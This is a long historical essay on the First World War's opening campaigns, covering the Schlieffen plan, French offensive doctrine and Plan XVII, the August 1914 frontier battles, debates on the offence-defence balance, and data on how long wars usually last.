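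By a rough calculation, the right wing was weaker than Schlieffen had planned mostly because Germany had a smaller army in the west than he had imagined. His plan put seven-eighths of 96 divisions on the right, or 84. Moltke's right wing of 26 corps had 52, assuming two divisions per corps, so it was 32 short. But Germany had only 68 divisions in the west, and seven-eighths of those would have been about 60. Moltke's decision to strengthen the left therefore accounts for about eight of the missing divisions, and the smaller army accounts for the other 24.

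Eight more divisions might still have filled the gap on the Marne. According to 1914-1918-Online, the troops Moltke added in Alsace-Lorraine were eight newly formed divisions, so he could choose where to put them. But on the right wing they would have relied on the same crowded roads and distant railheads as the troops already there. Sending them there would also have left fewer men to stop the French in Lorraine, a risk Schlieffen could accept more easily in 1905, when he expected no serious attack there.

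Ritter thought the plan had little chance from the start, and later critics have strengthened his case. In his study of military supply, Martin van Creveld argued that shortages did not decide the battle of the Marne, but that the German advance would have stalled soon afterwards even if the Germans had won. The railways could not be repaired fast enough, the horses were short of fodder and the men were worn out. Paris was another obstacle. Kuhl himself reckoned that the plan needed eight extra corps made from replacement troops. The army of 1914 could not spare them, which left too few troops for the encirclement on which the plan relied.

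The defenders' railways were a more basic problem, because a stronger right wing would not have solved it. As the Germans advanced, their supply lines grew longer, while the French got closer to their depots and the railway lines around Paris.

Other historians put more weight on chance and the commanders. Kluck could have stayed closer to Bülow. Moltke could have moved nearer the front, or kept the two corps he sent east. If Hentsch had been more hopeful when he reached the First Army, it might have fought on for another day. All of this is plausible, and the result on 9 September was probably not certain in advance. The battle might have gone differently if Joffre had been bolder or Moltke calmer.

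But the German army had no reserves behind its right wing when these accidents happened. A commander with fresh corps available could have plugged the gap without having to choose between protecting his flank and staying in contact with the neighbouring army. The evidence therefore supports Ritter and van Creveld on the campaign as a whole. With better luck Germany could perhaps have won on the Marne, but it is much harder to see how the same troops could then have surrounded the French army, as the plan required.

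### What a victory would have settled

A German success on 9 September would most likely have forced the French back to the Seine or beyond. The Allies might have lost Paris, with its factories and railway junctions, and France would have found it much harder to build up its war industry. But if the French army had retreated in reasonable order, it could have fought again, as it had after its defeats in August.

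Even if the Germans had destroyed the main French armies, France might have fought on, as it had after Sedan. If its government had given in, Germany would have escaped the two-front war and might well have won control of the continent. But its troops would then have gone east for a campaign that the General Staff had never worked out, against an enemy that Moltke did not expect to beat quickly. Britain would still have had its navy and its blockade.

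Germany's attack on France in 1940 is a partial comparison. One historian describes it as in the spirit of Schlieffen, though the Germans had tanks and aircraft that he never had. France asked for an armistice in about six weeks, but Britain refused to make peace, and the war went on for nearly five more years.

The historian Hans Delbrück thought that Germany should have defended in the west and attacked in the east. It could then have left Belgium alone, and British support for France would have been weaker. He expected a quick victory over the Russian armies in Poland. Zuber, writing about the eastern deployment of 1900-01, notes that Germany had only three railway lines for moving 44 divisions east, so its troops would have arrived barely sooner than the Russians. Attacking in the east would have avoided some of Germany's worst risks, perhaps including war with Britain, but it offered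 no more certainty of a short war than the march on France.

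## French offensive doctrine, Plan XVII and the Battle of the Frontiers

While the German right wing marched through Belgium in August 1914, the French army attacked in Lorraine and then in the wooded hills of the Ardennes. Historians call the fighting along the border that month the Battle of the Frontiers. The French lost almost all of these battles, and many writers have blamed their doctrine of *offensive à outrance*, or all-out attack. They usually trace it to Charles Ardant du Picq, Foch and Louis Loyzeau de Grandmaison, though the three soldiers taught rather different things.

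### From du Picq to Grandmaison

Du Picq, a colonel who died of wounds near Metz in August 1870, wanted to know why soldiers run away. In *Battle Studies*, he argued that two lines of men rarely collided in ancient battles. One side lost its nerve first, and most of the killing happened after it fled. Discipline, and comrades who knew one another well, could hold off fear for a time. Modern weapons made this harder because they forced men to spread out, away from their officers. Du Picq's theory applies to defenders as much as to attackers, and it doesn't imply that brave men can advance through rifle fire.

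Foch taught at the French staff college from 1895 and later ran it. Many officers there believed that France had lost in 1870 because its generals waited passively for the enemy. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914*, a French article that strongly defends General Édouard de Castelnau against Joffre, attributes the defeat more to a botched mobilisation and outdated artillery. Foch agreed with du Picq that morale decides battles, and taught that a commander loses when he accepts that he is beaten.

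Foch's teaching was more cautious than his calculations about rifle fire suggest. Franc's *L'évolution de la doctrine* lists Foch's principles of war as freedom of action, concentration of effort, economy of force and security. By security, Foch meant that an advance guard should find and hold the enemy before the commander risked his main force.

Grandmaison, a former pupil of Foch who headed the General Staff's operations section, thought French commanders had become obsessed with security. In two lectures to staff officers, he argued that an army that seized its enemy quickly would leave him no chance to do anything dangerous. "In the offensive," he said, "imprudence is the best security." The published lectures are dated February 1911, although Franc places them in 1912 and 1913.

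Franc argues that later readers were wrong to apply the advice in these lectures to a company attacking a trench, because Grandmaison's listeners dealt with the movement of whole armies. This is a fair defence of the lectures, but Grandmaison had also published a book in 1906 on training infantry for the attack. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, associates him with drilling conscripts in a few automatic actions, above all the bayonet charge.

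The French army issued new regulations in 1913. According to Theatrum Belli, they differed little from its rules of 1895 and 1904, or from the German infantry rules of 1906. All of them favoured attack regardless of losses, while acknowledging how destructive modern weapons had become. Under the French rules, infantry were also to use cover and advance in short rushes by small groups, with constant artillery support.

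The introduction to the 1913 regulations was much less careful. It described battles as mainly moral struggles, won by the side with the stronger will rather than the side with fewer losses, and said that "a single great battle will perhaps be enough" to decide the war. French officers could therefore read in an official text that losses mattered less than willpower and that the war might be short.

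It is unclear how many officers accepted all this. Sanders (2026), in *The Men Who Brought the Doctrine of the Offensive à Outrance*, describes a near consensus among the army's best minds. Castelnau, however, saw only confusion, and complained in a 1911 lecture to senior officers that staff college teachers and military writers were contradicting the regulations, and that a doctrine takes hold only through repeated training. Franc doubts that many units had even read the 1913 rules by the time war began.

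### The Dreyfus affair and the professional army

In 1894 a French military court convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying for Germany. He was innocent, but the army resisted clearing him for years, and republican politicians came to distrust the whole officer corps. The War Ministry secretly collected files on officers' religion and politics. In 1905 parliament cut military service from three years to two, which Cosson says the army took as an affront.

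Many republicans wanted to rely on reservists and briefly trained conscripts. Snyder argues that officers favoured the offensive partly because it required the long service these politicians wanted to cut. His *The Ideology of the Offensive* has a chapter on France subtitled "Offensive Strategy as an Institutional Defense".

The treatment of General Victor Michel fits this explanation well. Michel, who would have commanded the army in a war, expected the Germans to come through Belgium and proposed in 1911 to extend the French line north to meet them. To find enough men, he wanted to attach a reserve regiment to each regular one. His fellow generals rejected the plan as too defensive, and the government replaced him with Joffre.

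The historian Douglas Porch disputes Snyder's kind of explanation. According to *The March To The Marne*, a History Today review of his book, Porch denies that a professional army resentful over the Dreyfus affair caused the slaughter of 1914 by imposing its doctrine. He thinks historians must look at relations between soldiers and politicians long before Dreyfus.

Cosson almost reverses Snyder's argument that the doctrine was a way to oppose short service. He treats the all-out offensive as an adaptation to it, mainly a method of training men who served for only two years. A bayonet charge was easy to teach. More modern methods relied on each soldier's initiative, but officers found them too complicated and feared for their own authority.

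Both accounts could be partly right, since generals arguing with parliament had different problems from captains training recruits. Joffre fits Snyder's account badly, because he was a political moderate whom a republican government had chosen. Cosson also finds that the government and the General Staff agreed between 1911 and 1913 on a joint offensive with Russia. Other armies adopted offensive doctrines without a Dreyfus affair. The affair therefore can't explain why the French wanted to attack, but it may help explain why their generals had such a low opinion of reservists.

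### What Plan XVII decided

Plan XVII, which came into force in the spring of 1914, covered how the army would mobilise and where it would assemble. Two of the five French armies would face Lorraine, another would face Metz, and the Fifth Army would stand near the Belgian border. The Fourth would wait behind the centre, ready to move into the line farther north if the Germans entered Belgium. Joffre would decide what the armies did after they had assembled.

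The French government would not let Joffre enter Belgium before the Germans did, because France might then lose British support. Cosson points out that the French could therefore either let Germany move first or attack over difficult ground in Lorraine.

French officers had suspected since 1904 that a German attack might come through Belgium, but they expected a much narrower sweep, east of the river Meuse, because they did not think Germany had enough men for a wider one. Joffre estimated that Germany had 870,000 regular soldiers to France's 700,000, and that it would have to keep 175,000 facing Russia. That left 695,000 in the west, almost the same as the French number, but he did not count reservists.

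The Germans put reserve corps in the front line alongside regular ones. Roughly a third of their corps in the west were reserve corps, which gave them enough troops to defend Lorraine, hold the centre and march across the Meuse. French generals who thought their own reservists unfit for the opening battles had assumed that German generals thought the same of theirs.

Joffre gave his army commanders only a general idea of his intentions. In a secret directive of 7 February 1914, he announced that he would attack the German armies with all his forces together. He planned one attack on the right, between the Vosges mountains and the Moselle, and another on the left, north of a line from Verdun to Metz.

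According to Theatrum Belli, three of the five men who were to command armies tried to change Joffre's mind. Pierre Ruffey told him that events would not go as he expected, and Joffre replied that this was how he saw things. Charles Lanrezac sent a written objection, which a member of parliament found after the war in its unopened envelope. Castelnau drafted about fifty pages proposing that France wait to see where the Germans were strongest and then counterattack, and he later found them at the back of a drawer at headquarters.

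### The battles of August

The main French advance into Lorraine began on 14 August. The Germans withdrew for several days and then counterattacked on 20 August. At Morhange, Castelnau's Second Army faced four German corps with only three of its own, because Joffre had sent two others north. About 5,000 of its men died and 15,000 were wounded, while some 2,000 Germans were killed. The French First Army lost at Sarrebourg the same day.

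Joffre was meanwhile preparing a larger attack in the Ardennes. Reports showed that the Germans were strong in Belgium, and he concluded that they must be weak in the centre. This would have made sense if they had been using only regular troops, as he assumed. The nine corps of the French Third and Fourth Armies would then have faced six, but the two German armies opposite also had four reserve corps, which brought their total to ten.

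On the morning of 22 August, French columns marching north on separate roads through thick fog collided with German columns. At Rossignol the Germans trapped a French colonial division that had only one road for its retreat. More than 7,000 Frenchmen died there, by Theatrum Belli's count. Other figures put total French losses there, including wounded and prisoners, at about 11,600, against fewer than 4,000 for the Germans. In the Ardennes as a whole, the French lost about 42,600 men between 21 and 23 August and the Germans 14,900.

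Farther west, near Charleroi, Lanrezac's Fifth Army had about fifteen divisions against about eighteen German ones. It was preparing to attack across the river Sambre when the German Second Army crossed first. The German Third Army then threatened its flank from the Meuse. Lanrezac ordered a retreat on the evening of 23 August, which probably saved his army. The Germans had lost about 11,000 men. A widely repeated figure for French losses, 10,000 dead out of about 14,300 casualties, is hard to believe because wounded and captured men normally far outnumber the dead.

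Historians commonly estimate that 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August across all fronts. The number is uncertain because retreating regiments could not count the men they had left behind. If it is roughly right, about ten times as many French soldiers died that day as on an average day in the first four months of the war. Theatrum Belli gives 200,000 French killed, wounded and missing for 20-23 August alone, while another count gives 329,000 for the whole month to 5 September. Together, these figures would put three-fifths of the month's losses into four days, so the 200,000 figure is probably too high.

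The defeats left all or part of about ten French departments, home to more than two million people, under German occupation until 1918. The French army felt obliged to attack throughout 1915 to get them back.

### Why the French losses were so heavy

Doctrine explains why French troops were marching into the Ardennes, but it does much less to explain why they lost nearly three times as many men there as the Germans. Both armies were advancing, and both had regulations that favoured attack. German attackers could suffer just as badly. On 25 August a Bavarian corps near Nancy advanced in close ranks behind its flags, with colonels leading sword in hand and no contact with its artillery. Its commander wrote that his corps was "ruined" by evening.

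French troops were less well trained than German ones. According to Theatrum Belli, Germany had 22 camps large enough for a whole corps to manoeuvre, and France had four. Every German unit spent at least three weeks a year in camp, but only a third of French regiments went at all. Because conscripts also did the army's chores, a French captain never trained with more than half his company. He was used to shouting orders to 80 quiet men, but in battle he had to command nearly 300 under shellfire. A sergeant at Morhange wrote that his frightened men often fired at other Frenchmen, luckily too high.

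Theatrum Belli also credits training for the British success at Mons on 23 August, where experienced professionals inflicted heavy losses on the Germans. This comparison is not very fair, because the British were defending a canal and had to retreat the next day. The colonial troops at Rossignol were also professionals, and their defeat suggests that skill could not make up for marching blindly into a trap.

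French commanders received useful intelligence but often ignored it. By 12 August, French intelligence had worked out the organisation of the whole German army, partly from intercepted radio messages. Henri Berthelot, the staff officer with the most influence on Joffre's operations, distrusted these reports. He told people at headquarters that nobody was in front of the Second Army, although intelligence had detected several large German units near Morhange. He also assumed that German divisions could march no more than 25 kilometres a day, but some covered 45.

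The army had few other ways of finding the enemy. Joffre took three cavalry divisions from the armies in Lorraine and sent another cavalry corps to help the Belgians. Aerial reconnaissance was one of the best new ways to provide security, but many generals refused to believe their airmen. Foch, who had taught a generation of officers about security and now commanded a corps at Morhange, dismissed the airmen as jokers.

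French artillery relied on the 75-millimetre gun, which was excellent against troops its crews could see. The artillery regulations of 1910 stated that long range and large calibres were useless in the field. The German armies had 15-centimetre howitzers, directed by observers posted well forward, and could hit French batteries that could not reach them. One witness said a French battery could not fire four rounds before the Germans silenced it. Theatrum Belli blames General Alexandre Percin, the inspector of artillery, who saw no value in big guns. Percin was an ally of a radical politician and had been behind the secret files on Catholic officers, so this weakness, at least, did not come from conservative officers protecting the old army.

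Fog made all these problems worse. It hid targets from the French guns, and when it lifted, it left infantry and artillery exposed on the roads. French troops usually slept in villages and took time to assemble in the morning, while the Germans camped on the battlefield and could choose their ground first. An army that had advanced more slowly, behind strong advance guards, would have suffered less from the fog. The damage from the fog was therefore partly due to Joffre's decision to attack before he knew where the Germans were.

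The next battle in Lorraine shows how much circumstances mattered. The Germans pursued Castelnau towards a gap in the French fortifications near Charmes, where he beat them between 24 and 26 August. His men could not have become much better trained since Morhange, but now they were defending ground they knew, and the Germans were advancing within sight of the French 75mm guns. Castelnau had also put all 21 of his army's aircraft under his own control and used them to find the enemy's flank.

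### What Joffre said he had intended

After the war, Joffre claimed that his first attacks were meant to open the battle, not to win it at once. Some historians, notably Robert Doughty, have stressed his need to support Russia. France had promised to attack at the same time as its ally, and pressure in Lorraine might keep German troops there. If this was Joffre's aim, the attacks were a reasonable contribution to a coalition war despite the heavy casualties, and he had no short-war illusion.

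The timing supports this defence, since the advance into Lorraine began three days before Russia invaded East Prussia. Joffre also weakened the Second Army just before Morhange, which he would hardly have done if he had expected the decisive victory there.

But Joffre's orders show that he hoped for much more than this. The directive of February 1914 described attacks by the whole army, and on 8 August he again told his commanders that he meant to seek battle with all his forces united. The cavalry he withdrew on 14 August was meant to exploit a coming victory in Lorraine. In the Ardennes, the Fourth Army had orders to attack the enemy wherever it met him. Joffre did not limit his attacks or keep a large reserve, as a general can when he only wants to hold the enemy in place.

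On the morning of 24 August, Joffre wrote to the war minister to explain what had gone wrong, complaining that his corps, "despite the numerical superiority" he had arranged for them, had not shown the offensive qualities he had hoped for. He had expected to win in the Ardennes. Theatrum Belli adds that the French did not have superior numbers, but Joffre's belief that they did is further evidence that he expected a victory.

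Cosson is also sceptical of Joffre's later claim, given how confident French officers were before the war. Stewart (1967), in *Lanrezac, Joffre, and Plan XVII*, blames the heavy early losses largely on Joffre's "blindness" but admires his strength of will. It seems most likely that Joffre wanted to help Russia and also believed he could break the German centre. He may not have thought this would end the war. The surviving orders concern the first great battle, and he could have expected to win it while doubting that Germany would then make peace.

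### How the army recovered

Joffre gave up the offensive on 24 August and began to retreat. The same day he sent his armies a note on tactics that told them to prepare attacks with artillery and not to send infantry forward too early or from too far away. Much of this was already in the regulations. On 25 August he ordered the formation of the new army that would open the Battle of the Marne. As 1914-1918-Online's *Joffre, Joseph Jacques Césaire* recounts, he managed to turn a retreating army towards a counteroffensive.

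Joffre also dismissed dozens of generals, including Ruffey and Lanrezac, two of the three army commanders who had objected to his plans before the war. Some of the others had performed badly, but Lanrezac had seen the danger in Belgium sooner than Joffre. On 29 August his Fifth Army turned and struck the Germans at Guise, which slowed their pursuit. Joffre removed him a few days later. Castelnau, the third objector, stayed in command and held Lorraine, which freed troops for the new army.

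The French retreated more than 200 kilometres and their units held together, although du Picq might have expected men who had turned their backs on the enemy to panic. Some of their commanders also began to use reconnaissance better. On 2 September two French airmen saw that Kluck's army was turning away from Paris. Officers at Joffre's headquarters thought the report too vague to act on, but General Michel-Joseph Maunoury, who commanded the new army near Paris, happened to meet the airmen's captain in a corridor and took him seriously. He and Joseph Gallieni, the military governor of Paris, sent up another aircraft, which confirmed the report in time for Maunoury's attack.

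## Whether the defence really had the advantage

Van Evera and Snyder treat the pre-war faith in attack as a mistake, which assumes that defence had the advantage in 1914. The French losses that August and the trenches that followed strongly suggest that it did, but attackers had won most of the wars that officers studied before 1914, and between 1914 and 1916 they overran Belgium, Serbia and most of Romania. Whether the belief was wrong depends partly on whether it was about battles or whole wars, and on what officers could have known.

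### Plevna and the Boer War

In July 1877 an Ottoman army under Osman Pasha dug in at the Bulgarian town of Plevna, on the flank of a Russian invasion. His men had modern American rifles and plenty of ammunition. The Russians, later joined by Romanians, attacked the earthworks three times without success, losing close to 20,000 men in the September assault. They then surrounded the town and starved it until Osman surrendered in December. Less than two months later the Russians were near Constantinople and the Ottomans had signed an armistice. The entrenched riflemen had stopped every assault but delayed Russia's victory by only about five months.

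At Colenso in December 1899, Boer riflemen whom the British could hardly see inflicted more than 1,100 casualties and lost about 40 men. Roads to the Great War's *A Dubious Lesson Derived from the Boer and Russo-Japanese Wars* (2020) describes how quickly armies reacted to such defeats. From 1902, British manuals put more emphasis on defensive firepower. In 1904 the French stopped advancing elbow to elbow and adopted small groups that covered one another. But many officers disliked the change because they feared that scattered men would lose the will to attack.

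### What observers saw in Manchuria

The Russo-Japanese War seemed to offer a better test, since both armies had modern artillery and machine guns. Every great power sent observers. At Nanshan in May 1904, the Russians defended a ring of hills on an isthmus about 3,500 yards wide with trenches, minefields, barbed wire and searchlights. According to HistoryNet, nine Japanese charges failed with heavy losses. One division finally advanced by wading through the bay under covering fire from gunboats, and the Russians withdrew. The Japanese lost nearly 5,000 men.

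At Port Arthur, General Nogi Maresuke's army suffered more than 18,000 casualties in its first assault on the fortress and took only a few outlying forts. In later attacks, the Japanese captured a hill overlooking the harbour, from which they could direct artillery fire onto the Russian fleet. The fortress surrendered in January 1905. By then Japan had lost 90,000 men to fighting and disease, as many as Nogi had at the start.

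In *Men against Fire*, Howard (1984) argued that European officers understood well what such weapons did to attacking infantry. They concluded from Japan's victories that determined troops could still win if their army accepted the losses. The British general E. A. Altham wrote that, after these "glorious examples", well-trained infantry should regard no duty as impossible. Brigadier Launcelot Kiggell said that the bayonet, "or the fear of it", now won battles. William Balck, a German colonel who wrote on infantry tactics, agreed that the bayonet was the way to dislodge determined troops.

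Howard's argument makes the generals look less ignorant, but it doesn't justify their conclusion. The Japanese bayonet charges had a lot of help from gunboats at Nanshan and heavy howitzers at Port Arthur, while at Liaoyang and Mukden the Russians retreated when Japanese forces threatened to get behind them. Russian commanders also gave up positions that they might have held. A French or German general defending his own country was unlikely to do the same.

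Friedrich von Bernhardi, the German general who thought attack superior in war as a whole, noticed this difference himself. He wrote in *How Germany Makes War* (Bernhardi, 1914) that Japan had fought for its whole future, while Russia had fought for a limited aim that meant little to most of its people. He still used the Battle of Mukden as evidence for how attack would work in Europe.

Japan was also nearly exhausted by 1905. According to another HistoryNet article, its treasury was bankrupt and several regiments had refused orders to attack. Foreign officers may not have known about the refusals, but Japan's dependence on foreign loans was public knowledge.

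Overlooking the length of these wars is harder to excuse. Russia needed nine months to beat the Ottomans, Japan fought Russia for nineteen months, and Britain needed more than two and a half years to conquer the Boers. An officer could reasonably conclude from these wars that a persistent attacker would eventually win, but they gave him very little reason to expect victory in six weeks.

### Bernhardi's case for attack in war as a whole

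Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832, considered defence the stronger form of war. In a passage reproduced by Clausewitz Studies, he gave the defender all of the advantage of favourable ground and most of the advantage of surprise and of attack from several sides. But his view didn't make pre-war soldiers prefer to defend. Strachan (2010) finds that they read Clausewitz in several ways, all of them valid.

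Bernhardi agreed with much of Clausewitz's case for the defence in combat. A defender fires from cover, often at ranges he has measured beforehand, and can store as many cartridges as he likes. An attacker has to carry his ammunition and bring reinforcements through the same fire that hit the first wave. Bernhardi called machine guns essentially defensive weapons. He differed from Bloch over artillery, which he thought helped the attacker. The attacker's guns could stay hidden and shell a fixed position, while the defender's guns would eventually have to come into the open to hit moving infantry.

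His main argument was that a defender loses time responding. An attacker chooses where to strike and can gather his best troops there, while a defender has to guard every likely place. Once the attack begins, the defender must work out what is happening, decide what to do and move his reserves. He thought the size of modern armies made this delay worse. At Mukden the Russians had needed to form a new front against a Japanese army coming round their flank, and he expected a modern European army to need days to turn completely. He admitted that attacking was tactically harder than ever and required considerable superiority at the chosen point.

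This reasoning remained popular after the war began. On 3 October 1914 The Spectator (1914) asked its readers to imagine a town with ten miles of fortifications, where the attacker could send ten men against one at a single point and break through before help arrived. The magazine nevertheless thought Antwerp would probably hold out long enough for the Germans to give up the siege, but the city fell a week later.

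Bernhardi's argument fails if reserves arrive before the attacker can exploit his success. Suppose attacking infantry need two days to fight through ten kilometres of defences. If the defenders spend the first day loading their trains, a train moving at 30 kilometres an hour can still bring the first reserves from 720 kilometres away by the end of the second. Moving a whole corps takes longer, but its men arrive fresh, while the attackers have to advance on foot, as the Germans did on the Marne.

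Bernhardi was also wrong about the effect of army size. Van Evera points out that large armies help attackers only until they are big enough to cover an entire frontier. After that, there is no flank to go round, and every attack has to start as a frontal one. This had happened on the western front by the end of 1914.

His view of artillery proved right for a few weeks. In the Ardennes, German howitzers silenced French guns that their crews had placed in view. But he had conceded that the attacker would lose much of this advantage if observers in the air could find hidden batteries and correct the fire against them. He doubted that balloons could do this reliably in a large battle, but airmen with cameras and wireless sets were soon doing it for both sides.

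### Where attackers succeeded

How well defences held varied greatly from place to place. In the west, neither side moved the line far between the end of 1914 and the spring of 1918, except when the Germans withdrew to a shorter one in 1917. In the east, German and Austro-Hungarian troops broke through between Gorlice and Tarnów in May 1915 and drove the Russians back more than 300 kilometres in places. The armies in the east had weapons similar to those used in the west, but their front was more than twice as long and they held it more thinly. Russian troops were also short of shells.

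Bernhardi was partly right about the east, where attackers could still break through and manoeuvre. But even a huge success there did not force Russia to make peace. Russia kept fighting for two and a half more years and stopped only after a revolution.

Serbia offers an unusually good comparison because it repelled invasion in 1914 and collapsed under another within a year. Austria-Hungary invaded repeatedly in 1914, lost more than 200,000 men and ended the year back where it had started. In October 1915 it attacked again with German troops and heavy artillery, while Bulgaria struck from the east. The invaders occupied Serbia in about two months, and the remains of its army escaped over the mountains of Albania. Weapons technology had hardly changed between the invasions, but the invaders now had more men, better commanders and a new ally on Serbia's flank.

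Romania entered the war in August 1916 by invading Austro-Hungarian territory. German-led armies counterattacked through the Carpathians and across the Danube, and took Bucharest 101 days after Romania declared war. The Romanian army survived in the north-east with Russian help. A short, decisive campaign was still possible in 1916, but this one was fought against a badly equipped country caught between two enemy forces, and it did not end the wider war.

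Germany also occupied nearly all of Belgium from 1914 until the last weeks of the war. In Van Evera's theory, a strong defence reduces the reward for moving first, but in Belgium and northern France it had nearly the opposite effect. Germany took the ground in a few weeks, before its opponents had a continuous line, and then used trenches to keep it for four years. Even a government that fully understood firepower could have seen an advantage in moving first.

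Van Evera can answer some of this, because one of his measures of the offence-defence balance is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state "with comparable resources". By that standard Belgium, Serbia and Romania count for little, since their enemies were so much stronger. The failure of any great power to conquer another quickly matters more. But the three conquests are still evidence against any general claim that attack was hopeless in 1914.

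### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Serbia also shows why critics distrust the idea of a balance. If numbers, skill and allies can reverse the result within a year, it is unclear how much the balance explains. The political scientist Jack Levy complained in 1984 that scholars had used the term for several things, including the ease of taking territory, the ratio of troops an attacker needs and the benefit of striking first. These don't always go together. Levy found that historians also disagreed about which side technology had favoured in many periods, and he judged the concept too vague to be much use.

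Keir Lieber, who later argued that Germany's leaders understood the risks when they went to war, disputed the claim that war is more likely when technology favours attack. He studied railways, modern guns and rifles, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found little evidence that beliefs about the offence-defence balance had led states to start wars. Tanks are a familiar difficulty for the theory, because Germany conquered France in 1940 even though France and its allies had at least as many tanks.

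Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, wanted to keep the concept but make it depend mainly on how armies choose to fight. According to the review *Military Power* (2005), his later book of that name gives how armies use their forces as much weight as their size and technology. In his account, troops who spread out, use cover and coordinate movement with artillery can advance under fire that would destroy a dense line. Defenders must use similar methods, and keep reserves well back, to stop them.

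Evidence from the western front partly supports him. The British and French advanced about ten kilometres on the Somme in four and a half months of 1916. In March 1918 German troops advanced up to 65 kilometres in about two weeks, with very few tanks. They had learned to use short, intense bombardments and to send small groups past strongpoints. But they also had extra divisions from the east, thick fog and a weak British army in front of them, so better tactics explain only part of the advance. The offensive did not win the war, because the Germans outran their guns and supplies and the Allies brought up reserves.

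Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, who defended the theory in 1998, separated the offence-defence balance from skill by comparing what an attacker and a defender must each spend on forces, assuming that both fight as well as they can. This makes the idea much clearer, but it is hard to apply to 1914 because nobody yet knew the best way to attack a trench system. If "as well as they can" means using the methods of 1918, the defender's advantage in battle looks considerably smaller than it did to the men who attacked in 1915.

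Van Evera's ratings of Europe since 1789 take a broader approach, because they combine military technology and doctrine with geography, politics and diplomacy:

| Period | Side the balance really favoured | Side leaders thought it favoured | Great-power warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–56 | Defence | Defence | Low |
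| 1856–71 | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defence | Defence | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defence | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defence | Defence | Low |

The pattern fits Van Evera's theory well. He admits that the data are "rather sketchy", but says better data would have to be very different to overturn the result. He also finds that Prussia and later Germany, with the most exposed borders and the most tempting opportunities, started the most major wars.

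But the real and perceived balances differ in only one of the eight periods, 1890–1918. His evidence that mistaken beliefs matter more than reality therefore comes almost entirely from the war that inspired the theory.

Even that rating depends on how much weight each factor gets. Van Evera thinks military conditions favoured defenders in those years but diplomatic conditions favoured aggressors, and he rates the total as favouring defence. If diplomacy counted for more, the total would favour attack and the leaders' general belief would have been correct. The table would still link easy conquest with war, but it would no longer contain an example of leaders badly misjudging the balance. Van Evera says he gave each factor roughly the weight it has in standard histories, which were written after the war by people who knew about the trenches.

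### What officers could have known in 1914

The best-supported criticism of the planners is that they expected too much from victory in battle. France had fought on after Sedan, the elder Moltke had warned in public of a long war, and the wars of 1877 to 1905 had all lasted many months. Even without foreseeing the western front, planners had reason to doubt that one campaign would make France surrender. The war confirmed this doubt, in the east as well as the west.

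It is much less fair to blame officers for believing that infantry could capture trenches. The Japanese had done it in Manchuria, and attackers on the western front often took the first line too. After Manchuria, Bloch's forecast that armies would give up attacking already looked doubtful. Even a careful reader of the evidence could hardly have known how long the western front would stay fixed, or how many years armies would need to learn to break it.

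Officers could use the First Balkan War to argue either for or against attacking. In October 1912 the Bulgarian army attacked the Ottomans in Thrace and within about two weeks had driven them back towards Constantinople. In November it attacked the fortified line at Çatalca, which ran across the peninsula west of the city and had no open flank. The Ottomans held the line, and the Bulgarians lost thousands of men in two days.

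## How often wars are short

Most wars between states are short. The usual evidence comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of about a hundred wars since 1816 that each killed at least 1,000 soldiers in battle. The war that began in 1914 is among the longest of them, so the famous failure of short-war forecasts in that one case doesn't show that such forecasts are usually wrong.

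### How long wars last

Half of the wars that began between 1823 and 2003 were over within 139 days, and about a third within 74, according to freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026), a blog analysis of the database. The average was 408 days because a few long wars pull it up. The shortest war was the four-day Football War between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest was the main phase of the Vietnam War, at 3,734 days. The analysis found no tendency for wars to become longer or shorter over the two centuries.

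Political scientists working from similar lists of wars get similar results. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) counts 103 wars, with a median length of 120 days and an average of 419. *How Initiators End Their Wars?* (Slantchev 2003) counts 104, with a median of 5.6 months and an average of 14. Slightly more than half of all wars therefore end within six months, and by Weisiger's count 72 per cent end within a year.

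*How Does It End?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 26 per cent of interstate wars ended within 30 days and another 25 per cent within a year. Wars that lasted more than a year went on for over a decade on average, with sporadic clashes. The figures come from an Uppsala University database that starts in 1946 and includes much smaller conflicts.

The blog's figures imply that about 13 per cent of wars last longer than 1,141 days and about 7 per cent longer than 1,752. The First World War lasted 1,567 days, so roughly one war in ten lasts that long.

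Weisiger finds that only 10 per cent of wars both lasted more than a year and killed soldiers at a high rate, but these wars caused 86 per cent of all battle deaths. On average, each killed about 55 times as many soldiers as the average for other wars. A prediction that each war would end within a year would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, but the wars that lasted longer caused 95 per cent of the deaths.

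### The quick victories that drop out

Writers on military illusions usually start with a war that went badly. They have less reason to study quick victories such as Prussia's over Austria in 1866 or Germany's over France in 1940. Israel beat Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days in 1967, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six weeks in 1991. Recent disappointments attract more attention. American-led forces took Baghdad within weeks in 2003 but then fought insurgents for years. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has now outlasted the First World War, according to Saradzhyan's *In the Thick of It*.

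Suppose governments predict a quick war 100 times and are right 70 times. A historian who studies only the other 30 wars will find a mistaken forecast before every one. He might conclude that such forecasts are worthless, although most of them came true.

The databases record how long wars lasted, not what anyone expected, so they can't be used to judge how reliable these forecasts are. Governments that predict a quick war may be right more often than the overall share of short wars would suggest, since they know their own plans and can choose when to attack. They may also be right less often, if they make such promises mainly when they need to persuade a doubtful public.

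War databases omit some of the fastest conquests. Germany occupied Denmark within hours in April 1940, but too few soldiers died for the invasion to count as a separate war. A state that is sure to lose may also give in without fighting, so the record of wars leaves out many of the most one-sided contests.

Some of the quick wars looked risky beforehand. Weisiger points out that in 1866 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck had to consider that France or Russia might join Austria. If either had, the war might have spread much as the war of 1914 did.

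### Short and long, won and lost

The phrase "short war" often covers two separate predictions, that the fighting will end soon and that one's own side will win. Either can be right without the other, as these examples of states that attacked first show:

| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Prussia against Austria, 1866 | Argentina against Britain, 1982 |
| **Long** | Japan against Russia, 1904–05 | Germany, 1914–18 |

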